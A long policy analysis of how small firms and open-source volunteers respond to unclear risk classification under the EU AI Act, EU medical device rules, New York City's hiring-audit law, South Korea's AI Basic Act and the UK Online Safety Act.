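The phrase "information which is used to take decisions" could describe nearly all medical software. Official guidance from 2019 still left some products in class I, such as an app that estimates when a user is fertile to help her conceive. An app that makes the same estimate for contraception belongs in class IIb, because a different rule covers contraceptives. Only the contraceptive app needs review by a notified body, even though the code for the two apps could be almost identical.

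In 2024 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg read Rule 11 broadly in a case about an app that collects patients' photos and answers about skin problems and passes them to dermatologists. The maker had self-certified the app as class I, but the court held that it belonged at least in class IIa. Like the hiring startup, the maker could point out that its software only gathered information and that a professional made the decision. A competitor brought the case under unfair competition law. Competitors know the market, and those that have paid for certification have a strong motive to look for firms that have not.

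Software that was lawfully in class I before May 2021 and now needs a notified body can stay on sale until the end of 2028, if its maker applied for certification by May 2024 and does not significantly change its design or purpose. This gives a small firm a reason to avoid significant changes to an old product, even those that would make it better for patients. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on the market creates the same incentive.

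Evidence on withdrawn products is weaker. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, many manufacturers said they planned to drop products or launch new ones outside the EU first. But the survey covered all kinds of devices, from implants to test equipment, and most complaints were about the cost of certification and the wait for a notified body. A firm may drop a product because certification takes 18 months, even if it has no doubt about the product's class.

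Makers can also avoid the regulation by describing a product as something other than a medical device. The regulation excludes software for lifestyle and well-being, and a product's status depends on the purpose its maker intends. In 2012 the Court of Justice considered BioSemi's system for recording brain activity, which the company did not sell for medical use. The court decided that measuring something in the human body does not by itself make a product a medical device. A startup can therefore lawfully sell a sleep tracker for "better rest" without a certificate, while a competitor needs one to sell a tracker with similar sensors for detecting sleep apnoea.

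No register lists the wellness apps that should be classed as medical devices, so the evidence comes from individual cases. One of the clearest comes from the United States, where Owlet, which began as a startup, sold a sock that measured babies' heart rate and blood oxygen and alerted parents to worrying readings. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration told Owlet that the sock was a medical device. Owlet stopped selling it in the United States and a few months later introduced a version without the alerts. It then sought authorisation for the alerts and received it in 2023.

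Owlet's first response was a real redesign, because the new sock no longer had the alerts. Keeping them and renaming them "wellness notifications" would have been arbitrage. The redesign also had a drawback that a count of withdrawn products would not show: parents who wanted the alerts had to wait about two years for an authorised version.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Rule 11 so that more software could stay in the lower classes, which suggests that it considers the present rule too strict for some products. The proposal also suggests to small firms that have already paid a notified body that complying early with an unpopular rule may prove unnecessary.

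### Hiring tools in New York City

Local Law 144 is the closest of the four to the hiring startup's problem. Since July 2023, the city has enforced its ban on using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor decides much of how to do the audit, including what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

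The law covers a tool only if it issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions based on other factors. An agency that uses the hiring startup's marks could say that it gives more weight to interviews, and would then probably fall outside the law. The same marks may well make the tool high-risk under the AI Act, because the Commission does not require an output to outweigh everything else.

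This law places the duty on the employer, while the AI Act places it mainly on the provider. One advantage is that the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give to a score. It also means that an outsider cannot determine from the software whether the law applies.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 13 notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, which means that less than 5% of the employers had published an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites other researchers who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

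These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, or may give a tool's score too little weight to meet the definition. Others may notify candidates by email or post, where a student browsing their websites would not see the notice. Because employers judge their own coverage, an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

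The published audits may make the tools look fairer than they are. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, and American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or vendors may have fixed problems before the audit. But an employer with a ratio of 0.7 also has a reason to decide that its tool does not "substantially assist" anyone, because publishing the figure could help a rejected applicant sue.

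*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* says employers have "unfettered" discretion to decide whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. That is too strong as a description of the law, since the city can investigate an employer and disagree, but it was close to the truth in practice. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

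RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff later found 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of those employers might be able to show that they complied, but a gap that large suggests that the city's methods were a bigger obstacle than the wording of the law, at least for these companies.

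The city also depended heavily on complaints. It received only two about these tools in the two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right agency. Better call handling would only partly help, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, and that applicants in those cases often do not know a tool has screened them.

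An employer unsure whether the law applied therefore risked little by not publishing an audit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, although each day of use counts as a separate violation. Publishing an audit meant paying for it, telling the city that the employer used such a tool, and giving potential plaintiffs a number to cite. Few small employers would do that unless someone was likely to check.

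A vendor's incentive to audit its tool depends on what employers ask for. Several employers can rely on one audit of the same tool under certain conditions, so a vendor can commission one and use it to win customers. A startup whose customers have all decided that they are outside the law doesn't have this incentive, so it never finds out whether its tool treats applicants differently.

### Colorado's law, which never took effect

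Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It covered AI that makes, or is a "substantial factor" in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. To be a substantial factor, an AI output had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. The word "capable" makes this wider than New York's test, because it includes marks that could alter an outcome but usually don't. The founders would have found it hard to argue that their marks could never alter a decision.

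The law also exempted tools that perform a narrow procedural task or detect patterns in past decisions, much like two of the four conditions in the AI Act's filter. A developer selling in both Colorado and the EU would have faced nearly the same uncertainty under each law, with different officials to resolve it.

Colorado lawmakers first postponed the 2024 law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it could apply, they replaced it with a narrower law on automated decision-making, which starts in January 2027 and applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Colorado therefore has no compliance record. Small firms that prepared early for the 2024 law spent money on duties that lawmakers then removed or rewrote, and those that waited avoided the expense. After delays in both Colorado and the EU, developers may reasonably conclude that they are better off waiting.

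### High-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It defines "high-impact" AI as AI that may significantly affect people's safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area, such as health care, transport or the assessment of school pupils. Another listed area is decisions about individuals, and the Act gives hiring and loan screening as examples. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (Jeong 정, 2026) presents a column by the lawyer Lee Keun-woo, who thinks staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting could also count, because the Act's examples are not a complete list.

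Firms must review their product before they supply it. Under the ministry's guidelines, they check first whether the product falls in a listed area and then how serious its effect is. Seriousness depends on factors such as how many people the AI affects, what happens if it fails and how far a human really intervenes. Lee contrasts software that corrects typing errors in CVs with software that ranks applicants. He also warns that a manager's signature will not help a firm whose staff simply copy the ranking. The Commission's draft is similar in all these respects, and it leaves the same gap between the two examples, where the hiring startup's product falls.

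A firm that is still unsure can ask the science ministry to confirm whether its AI is high-impact. It must first reach its own view, then submit a description of the product and a summary of the training data. Lee advises firms to allow for the wait in their launch plans, since a reply can take a long time. A free help desk answers faster but does not decide whether an AI is high-impact.

Firms used the help desk heavily at first. Digital Today's *MSIT publishes casebook for AI Basic Act help desk* reports 552 consultations in about ten weeks, with 132 in the first week and 44 in the ninth. The ministry attributes the fall to better understanding. That may be part of the reason, but the most worried firms would have asked first anyway.

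The share of questions about high-impact status also rose. In the first ten days, according to Digital Today, 16 of 94 online questions (17%) were about it. Cho (조, 2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that by late September the desk had received 461 online questions, 117 of them (25%) about high-impact status. Doubt about the label therefore seems to have lasted longer than simpler doubts about the law. A law professor Cho interviewed thinks people with different points of view could disagree about what counts as a "significant impact". He wants binding law, rather than a ministerial notice, to settle the test.

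Firms asked even more often about transparency, such as how to label AI-generated content. Those questions made up 212 of the 461. More firms have transparency duties, but the penalties may also matter. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, lists fines of up to 30 million won (less than €20,000) for failing to tell users about AI in advance. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that a firm that breaches the high-impact rules faces a fine of that size only after it ignores an order to correct the problem.

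None of these figures show how many firms formally asked for confirmation or what the ministry answered. Small firms have a reason not to ask. In *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, a startup representative told Asia Business Daily that having a help desk is completely different from submitting material to it, which is harder for smaller companies. The formal procedure requires more than the help desk does. A startup whose main asset is its technology may be reluctant to give the government a summary of its training data for an answer it might not like.

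Most startups had done very little to prepare when the law took effect. Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean startups, surveyed 101 AI companies in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*. Only 2%, or two companies, were preparing a plan. Another 48.5% did not know the details, and 48.5% knew about the law but were not responding adequately. The ministry did not release its guidelines until the day before the law took effect, so some of the delay was sensible. The survey also does not show how many of the companies made anything that could be high-impact.

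Yet some of the few reports of small developers being too careful also come from Korea. Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance told Asia Business Daily that startups increasingly treat their technology as high-impact in advance and develop it cautiously, because they fear the law will ruin a product after they have built it. This is one expert's impression, and her organisation speaks for startups, but it describes the kind of over-compliance that was largely missing from the European interviews. Cautious development can also mean dropping a feature, which would be closer to redesign.

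*어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (Kim [김], 2026), a report on a legal seminar in Seoul, describes a milder form of caution. The lawyer Kang Ji-won said at the seminar that companies were considering their own "medium-risk" tier for services that fall outside the high-impact category but could still harm consumers. A company can then do some testing and monitoring without accepting all the high-impact duties. For a small firm with one product whose status is unclear, this may be a better use of money than a legal opinion, because the testing is useful whether or not the product counts as high-impact.

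Kang also identified an argument that companies could use to place themselves outside the law. The Act applies to businesses that provide AI, so a lender that builds its own screening tool could argue that it provides loans and only uses AI internally. Kang did not endorse this argument and wants lawmakers to rule it out. Korea's main business federation assumes that the Act does cover internal tools. Park (박, 2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reports its complaint that AI for internal use faces the same rules as AI for customers. A lender might therefore prepare to comply or do nothing, depending on which reading it accepts.

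Companies can tolerate this disagreement because hardly anyone is checking. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry will generally put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Choi (최, 2026) reports in *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직* that the agency that helps run the high-impact rules has eight people working on them, all of whom have other duties. The agency's plans put the high-impact work at about 30%. If that is the share of each person's time, the whole country has the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff for it.

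The rules are still changing. Seoul Shinmun (서울신문, 2026) reports in *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”* that the ministry is revising its guidelines on the high-impact test and hopes to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest. One bill proposed in parliament, which Ahn (안, 2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, would add job assignment and personnel management to the high-impact areas. This would settle the doubt about whether those tools are covered, though their makers hope for a different outcome.

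### When doubt leads to silence and when to caution

Firms stayed silent most often in New York, where employers seldom published anything and the city seldom checked. The people the audits protect were in no position to demand one. The low likelihood of inspection and the lack of pressure from customers are both consistent with this. The law's design also gives employers a reason not to publish, since publishing an audit makes them easier to investigate and sue.

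Makers of medical software found it harder to stay silent about their classification. Hospitals and insurers often ask for proof of certification, and a competitor can sue without waiting for an official to act. Firms in doubt had to choose a class and a description that customers would see, so their doubt affected the product itself, as with the sock that lost its alerts. Because customers and competitors both put pressure on these firms, it is unclear from the medical cases which matters more.

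South Korea is a better test of the effect of inspection alone. Investigations are on hold, and fines are small and come only after a warning, so the deterrence model predicts that firms will do little. The Startup Alliance survey fits that prediction, but the model doesn't explain why some startups assume they are high-impact. They may be planning past the grace period, because a startup designing a product in 2026 expects to sell it for years after the period ends, and changing the design later would cost more. Customers may also be asking questions, as they do in Germany, but nobody has measured this in Korea.

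The expense and delay of being careful matter as much as either explanation. Under the GDPR, a firm in doubt can write an assessment, keep it on file and go on selling the same product. Many firms probably do this even where inspections are rare, although no count exists to confirm it. A firm that is cautious about Rule 11 has to pay a notified body and wait for it, so a small maker has much more reason to look for a way to describe its product as a wellness product.

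Four laws are too few to separate these influences, especially as they cover different industries and bind different parties. New York may soon offer better evidence. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised improvements. Suppose researchers repeated the check of 391 employers after a year of stricter enforcement and found many more audits. Because the definition of a covered tool has not changed, fear of inspection would be the most likely cause, which would mean that many of the employers with no audit in the first check had been covered all along.

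Evidence from South Korea will be harder to interpret because the grace period could end as early as January 2027, the same month the ministry hopes to publish clearer guidelines. If startups then begin to classify their products more carefully, it may be because they understand the test better or because they expect someone to check.

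## Open-source and volunteer developers

Some AI developers have no customers, no company and no income from their software. They publish code under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for free, and they often don't know who uses it. The AI Act exempts much of this software, but not if it is high-risk. Before relying on the exemption, a volunteer therefore has to decide whether the system is high-risk, just as the hiring startup does.

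### The exemption in Article 2(12)

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems. The exemption does not cover systems that fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law shows that lawmakers did not change this wording in July 2026.

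The exemption relieves open-source developers of little, because the Act requires almost nothing of ordinary systems anyway. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds the exemption very limited in scope. She also objects that the Act does not precisely define an open-source AI system, which she thinks encourages "openish" ones. For example, a company might publish a trained model but keep the training data secret. Kazeeva concludes that the law discourages people from maintaining open-source projects in Europe. She may be right, but she bases this on the legal text rather than a count of projects.

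Volunteers whose software has an Annex III use but qualifies for the filter may gain the most from the open-source exemption. On a literal reading, the whole Act doesn't apply to such a system if it is open-source, because it is not high-risk. The volunteers would then not have to write the assessment or register the system. An authority could object that this paperwork is supposed to establish that the system is not high-risk.

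### When free software counts as commercial

Hartnett, co-founder of Progressio AI, pointed out in 2024 that the Act covers a high-risk open-source system only if someone places it on the market or puts it into service in the EU. Placing a system on the market means supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity". Supplying free software can still be commercial, as when a company gives away a basic version to attract buyers for a better one.

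The AI Act does not define commercial activity. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product law, last revised in 2022, it depends on how regularly someone supplies a product and with what intentions, and occasional supplies by hobbyists normally don't count. The preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, gives more detail. It lists charging for technical support as a sign of commercial activity if the price does more than cover costs, but excludes accepting donations without a profit motive. A court might apply these ideas to the AI Act, although they were written for other products.

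The definition of "putting into service" does not mention commercial activity, so it gives volunteers less protection. The phrase means supplying a system for first use directly to the deployer, or for one's own use in the EU. A student who writes a program for ranking job applicants and installs it at a local charity could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system without earning anything. It is less clear whether someone who only posts the program on a public website supplies it "directly" to whoever downloads it. If so, the commercial condition would protect very few volunteers, which is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers intended this reading.

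### Parts of someone else's system

Most open-source AI code is a part that other people build into a finished product. Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a part for a high-risk system must normally make a written agreement with the system's provider. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the agreement must cover, among other things, the information and capabilities the provider needs to comply with the Act.

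Suppliers who publish their parts under a free and open-source licence do not have to make such an agreement. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this as one of the Act's four open-source exemptions. Without it, the developer of a popular library (code that other programmers reuse) might have to negotiate with hundreds of firms. But a startup that builds a high-risk product on a volunteer's library still has all of a provider's duties and no right to the volunteer's help, so it must test the library itself or buy a similar one from a vendor who will sign an agreement.

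The exemption for parts does not cover general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which have their own open-source rules. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the developers of such models are exempt from some duties if they earn no money from the model and publish its architecture, parameters and usage information. Someone who adapts an existing model may also become its provider, particularly if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few volunteers could afford.

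The Act's preamble also withdraws the open-source exceptions from components that earn money, whether through a price, paid support or the use of personal data for unrelated purposes. Putting code in a public repository does not by itself count as earning money. Neither do transactions between microenterprises, which are firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

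### A ranking library inside a hiring tool

Suppose a volunteer publishes a library that sorts texts by how well they match a query, and writes on the project page, "Use it for anything." A firm downloads the library, adds an interface for recruiters and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants.

The firm is the provider of the hiring tool because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The volunteer does not have to sign an agreement with the firm or answer its emails, because they supplied a part for free under an open-source licence.

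The words "use it for anything" probably don't make the volunteer's work high risk while the volunteer publishes only the library. The Commission's rule that broad descriptions can bring high-risk uses into a product's intended purpose applies to AI systems. According to the Act's preamble, even a trained model is not a system until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. If the volunteer also released a finished program with a search box and an upload button, those words could make hiring one of its intended uses. The Act would still not apply to the volunteer if the release was non-commercial and did not put the program into service.

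| What the volunteer does | Likely position | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes only the library | Exempt supplier of a part | Very little |
| Sells support to the hiring firm | Supplier who may have to sign an agreement | Whether the exemption also ends for users who pay nothing |
| Hosts a free demonstration that ranks recipes | At most the provider of a low-risk system | Whether a broad description still brings in hiring |
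| Hosts a free demonstration that ranks sample CVs | Possibly the provider of a high-risk system | Whether the demonstration is commercial or puts a system into service |
| Sells access to a hosted version "for anything" | Probably the provider of a high-risk system | How clearly the terms and marketing would have to exclude hiring |

Selling support does not make the volunteer the provider of the hiring tool, since the firm still develops and markets it, but it probably ends the volunteer's exemption from the written agreement. If the volunteer counts as a microenterprise, the exception for transactions between microenterprises should apply if the firm has five employees, but not if it has two hundred. The preamble does not specify whether the volunteer would also need agreements with the library's other users. A sensible authority would probably expect one only with the paying customer,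 since it would be strange if one support contract obliged the volunteer to make agreements with every firm that had downloaded the code.

A hosted demonstration changes more, because visitors can use it as a complete system. Its example data become part of how the volunteer presents the software. If visitors see a job advertisement and ten invented CVs ranked by merit, the volunteer has shown them a hiring tool, even if the page says the software is for research. Programmers could learn the same thing about the library from a demonstration that ranks recipes, without that risk. It is also safer not to advertise paid work in the demonstration, because that would make it look commercial.

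The volunteer can reduce the remaining doubt by stating which uses the model is not intended for. BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built and released in 2022, came with documentation that put scoring people for employment, education or credit outside its intended uses. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write, but many developers leave it out. *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards* (Liang et al., 2024) examined documentation pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the section on limitations was among those they most often left empty.

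According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), the Commission plans to issue guidelines on the supply chain in 2026. These may settle some of these questions. Academic accounts tend to focus on larger players. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the chain into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, none of which describes the developer of a small ranking library.

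### Licences that forbid a use or a place

A developer can forbid certain uses in the licence instead of describing what the software is for. BLOOM's licence, for instance, bans fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al., 2024) estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

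That figure does not show 40,000 developers reacting to the AI Act, which lawmakers had not yet adopted. The licences' creators wanted to prevent harm, and some developers had to include the restrictions. For example, the licence of Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, requires anyone who shares an adapted version to pass them on.

A volunteer whose licence bans use in hiring may lose the open-source exemption. Under the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition, an open-source licence cannot restrict use in any field of work. The AI Act's preamble similarly describes free and open-source software as software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission rejects licences limited to non-commercial use but allows proportionate restrictions meant to prevent serious risks. It is uncertain whether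 an authority would allow such restrictions for a small library. The volunteer can avoid the problem by stating the limits in the system's description rather than in the licence, because intended purpose depends on what the provider writes about the system.

Some licences exclude the EU. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it withheld the image-reading models from people living in the EU and companies based there. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator, in December 2024.

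These cases are weak evidence about small developers, since both companies have large legal departments. Nor are they clear evidence about the AI Act, because when Meta first announced that it would withhold such models from the EU, it was in a dispute with European privacy regulators about using people's posts as training data. The exclusions do affect small developers as customers, because a startup in Lyon cannot legally build on Llama 4, which is available to its competitors in Toronto.

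### What open-source developers did about the GDPR

The GDPR gives a better idea of how open-source developers respond to a vague law. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (Franke, Brantly and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 56 open-source developers and examined 31,462 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Half of the pull requests mentioned the GDPR, and the rest were a random sample from the same projects.

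Of the 56 developers, 41 said the law had affected how they worked. Ten named vague requirements as their biggest difficulty, and eleven named the handling of user data. One developer did not know how long a project may keep data or what counts as personal information, and complained that developers remove useful features to be safe. Another said that even the legal team struggled to interpret the law, so the developers had to change their design many times.

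Only 15 respondents had consulted a lawyer. One respondent said legal advice would be "extremely expensive" for a global open-source project, and another said projects can't afford to support their own maintainers, let alone a legal team. The others relied on training, online articles or their own judgement. One respondent who used articles found many of them incomplete or wrong.

The median GDPR pull request added 57 lines of code and touched four files, while the median comparison pull request added 19 lines and touched two. GDPR pull requests also stayed open for a median of 418 days, compared with less than two days for the others. Franke and colleagues rated these statistical effects as small. The comparison also has a weakness, because many ordinary pull requests only fix a typo or a small bug, while a system for deleting user accounts needs more code whether or not a law requires it.

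In the survey, negative comments about GDPR far outnumbered positive ones, yet the language of GDPR pull requests was no more negative than that of other pull requests. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, especially since 42 of the 56 respondents came from open calls on Twitter and Reddit. Or developers may be more polite when they review each other's code.

The researchers looked for people who had worked on GDPR compliance, so they would have missed volunteers who had never heard of the law and those who had abandoned a project because of it. Some respondents also had company lawyers to ask. The findings therefore apply more to developers who tried to comply than to those who ignored the law or gave up.

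### Volunteers who closed their forums

Some volunteers gave up running their websites when the UK's Online Safety Act took effect. Under the Act, websites where users can post to one another are responsible for protecting them from illegal and harmful content. It covers hobby forums as well as Facebook, and the forums' owners often had no compliance budget.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, every site had to assess its risk of illegal content by 16 March 2025. Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1* explains that even the owner of a hamster forum had to consider 17 categories of priority illegal content, including terrorism. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

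In December 2024, the operator of London Fixed Gear and Single Speed, a cycling forum, announced that it would close the day before the new duties applied. Just over 300 other forums on the same servers, with 275,000 monthly users in total, would also close. In *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025*, the operator admitted that the risk seemed low at first glance, but said that people the operator had moderated had retaliated with fake copyright notices and attempts to get the site's domain revoked, and that the Act now created "a massive liability".

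The owner of the Hamster Forum closed it too, when it had about 850 members, and described the results in *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a discussion thread for people who run forums. The forum reopened in May 2025 with 45 of those members and had recovered to 622 about a year after the closure. The owner had also shut a second forum, whose members moved to Discord, a large commercial chat service, and did not come back.

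Other volunteers kept their sites online but removed a feature or blocked UK visitors. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a list kept by volunteers who preserve websites, includes a forum for the Ada programming language that announced it would switch off private messages, which is a form of redesign. The Hamster Forum's owner also removed private messages between members, and reported that nobody seemed to mind. Archive Team's list also includes repo.or.cz, a free host for open-source code, which exited the UK market in July 2025 when it began blocking UK visitors.

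Ofcom, the UK regulator, tried to calm these fears in *Helping small services navigate the Online Safety Act*, which told small sites they were unlikely to need to shut down. A low-risk site needs only basic measures, such as clear terms, a way to complain, the ability to remove illegal posts quickly and a named contact. Ofcom also said it did not intend to penalise small, low-risk services that try to comply in good faith. More than 200 people signed up for a February 2025 webinar where an Ofcom official spoke to small sites. But the organisers' newsletter, Indie and Community Web Compliance's *#4*, still listed proportionate enforcement as unresolved.

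The UK government refused to exempt small sites from the Online Safety Act. In its reply to the UK Parliament petition *Repeal the Online Safety Act*, which had 550,137 signatures, it argued that this would also exempt small forums that encourage suicide or self-harm. That is a serious argument against exempting sites by size alone, but it does not justify making the paperwork hard to understand.

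Gilbert (2025), in *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?*, tried Ofcom's process himself and found links that led in circles, an 84-page guide and a 33-page form. He supports the Act but sympathised with part-time owners who found the process too much. Yet one forum owner in *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums* finished a risk assessment in about 15 minutes. The two may have had very different ideas of how thorough an assessment must be, which would suggest that the requirement was unclear.

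Far fewer forums closed than the headlines suggested. *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws* (Attenborough, 2025) reported that dozens had closed or blocked British users. Gilbert cites the lawyer Neil Brown's count of 22 closures and says the cycling and hamster forums are back online. Those 22 are a tiny share of the more than 100,000 services that Ofcom estimates the Online Safety Act covers, though Brown's count will miss forums that disappeared without an announcement. Lists of announcements can overcount closures. Blocked's *Online Safety Act*, a campaign group's list of shutdowns, includes a Sunderland football forum that Archive Team found online with recent posts on 25 March 2025.

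Forum owners disagreed about why forums were closing. In *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, one argued that owners of dying forums were using the law as an excuse, and another replied that they would not have closed without it. Both could be right about the same forum, since a small extra burden is enough to make a tired volunteer with few active members close it.

Enforcement gave hobby forums little reason for alarm. Linklaters reports that Ofcom concentrated in its first year on services it suspected of doing nothing or next to nothing to comply. AVS Group received the largest fines, £1 million for lacking effective age checks and £50,000 for not answering a request for information. None of the fines Linklaters describes went to a hobby forum. But owners had to decide before they could know this, because the 2025 deadline came before the first fines.

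These closures are evidence of burden and fear more than of doubt about whether the Act applied. The owners generally knew that it did, but they did not know how much work would satisfy Ofcom, or whether an angry former member could use the law against them. Ofcom put the cost for small sites at a few thousand pounds at most, but that is a lot for someone who runs a forum for free. The hiring startup stays in a market as long as its expected profit exceeds its costs, whereas a volunteer has no profit to set against even a small risk of a ruinous fine.

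The ranking library's developer has less reason to quit, because publishing a library brings hardly any duties under the AI Act. A volunteer who reads only the headline penalties may not realise this. The Act's lower cap on fines applies to small and medium-sized enterprises, and under EU law an enterprise must engage in economic activity. Read literally, this means a pure hobbyist who did become a provider would face the full €15 million maximum. No sensible authority would impose that fine, but the forum owners were reacting to maximum fines of the same size.

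If the library's author stops working on it, the effect will be less visible than when a forum closes. Firms that have already downloaded the code can normally keep using it under the licence, but nobody may be left to fix its bugs or security holes. The hiring tool would stay on sale with an unmaintained part, which the firm would have to repair or replace to meet its own duties.

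## Whether official guidance and sandboxes reduce the doubt

Some volunteers closed their forums despite Ofcom's guides and webinar. The EU is relying on websites, help desks and *regulatory sandboxes* to give AI developers similar help. In a sandbox, a firm tries out a product under a regulator's supervision. The founders of the hiring startup want to know whether their requirement marks make the tool high-risk, but most of this help does not answer that question.

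### Help desks and online tools

The AI Act Service Desk opened in October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* describes its three main tools: a searchable copy of the law, a Compliance Checker that suggests which duties apply, and a form for sending questions to a team of experts. *Single Information Platform to support AI Act implementation*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, explains that users can ask how to classify a system, write in any official EU language, and receive the reply by email. The founders could therefore describe their marks and ask how to classify their system.

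The reply would give the founders little legal protection. The European Commission's *Legal notice* for the site describes its information as general, not intended for any firm's particular circumstances, and not legal advice. The reply also would not bind a national authority. EU courts sometimes hold officials to precise and unconditional assurances, but general information with a disclaimer is unlikely to count as one. The reply might still help the founders show that a mistake was honest, provided they had described the product accurately.

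The Compliance Checker works best for people who already understand their legal position. In ZwillGen's *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), lawyers who tried it praised its clear steps and links to the relevant articles. But users had to state whether they were a provider or a deployer, which the lawyers' clients often need help to work out. The tool also listed five elements of the legal definition of an AI system, and apparently placed a product outside the Act unless the user ticked all five. ZwillGen expects some unsure users to tick every box to be safe, and others to read the list narrowly and conclude that the Act doesn't cover their product. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes the tool as a beta version. *Get your AI Act together*, a review by the law firm Reed Smith, recommends it as a starting point that will not make any key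 decisions for the user.

Some countries run their own help desks. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025), opened one in July 2025, mainly for small and medium-sized firms and startups. According to heise online's *Federal Network Agency launches AI helpdesk to better advise companies on usage*, it includes an interactive "Compliance Compass". The German AI Association, KI Bundesverband (2026), welcomed plans for a coordination centre at the same agency because companies would at last have a clear contact point. Germany's draft implementing law also gives the agency a leading role in enforcement, so its advice should be a better guide to a German inspection than an email from the European Commission, though it would not bind the French authority if a startup also sold in France.

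Neither the Commission nor the Bundesnetzagentur seems to have published how many questions small firms ask, how long they wait for answers, or how many of the questions concern classification. South Korea's ministry has published such figures for its help desk. Without European figures, nobody can tell whether the European desks mostly help developers with hard cases or explain deadlines.

### What a sandbox offers

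The amended Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with other countries (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The original deadline was a year earlier. The European Commission's draft rules for sandboxes would let any provider within the Act's scope apply if it meets the conditions, so small developers would not have to settle their risk tier first.

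A participant in a sandbox agrees a plan with the authority, develops and tests its system under supervision for a limited time, and receives guidance on what the law requires. Small firms generally pay nothing to take part. At the end, the authority writes a report that other authorities must take positively into account when they assess the product. A participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, although it remains liable for harm to others.

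A sandbox's immunity from fines is stronger protection than anything a help desk can offer, but it is unclear how long the immunity lasts after a firm leaves. The Act does not make the sandbox's report a binding classification. A regulator could still order the startup to withdraw its product later, which would cost the startup far more than a fine.

The sandbox deadline also falls only four months before the high-risk rules for hiring tools start. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and trials take six months, as they do in the UK's financial sandbox, even the first participants will finish after the rules apply.

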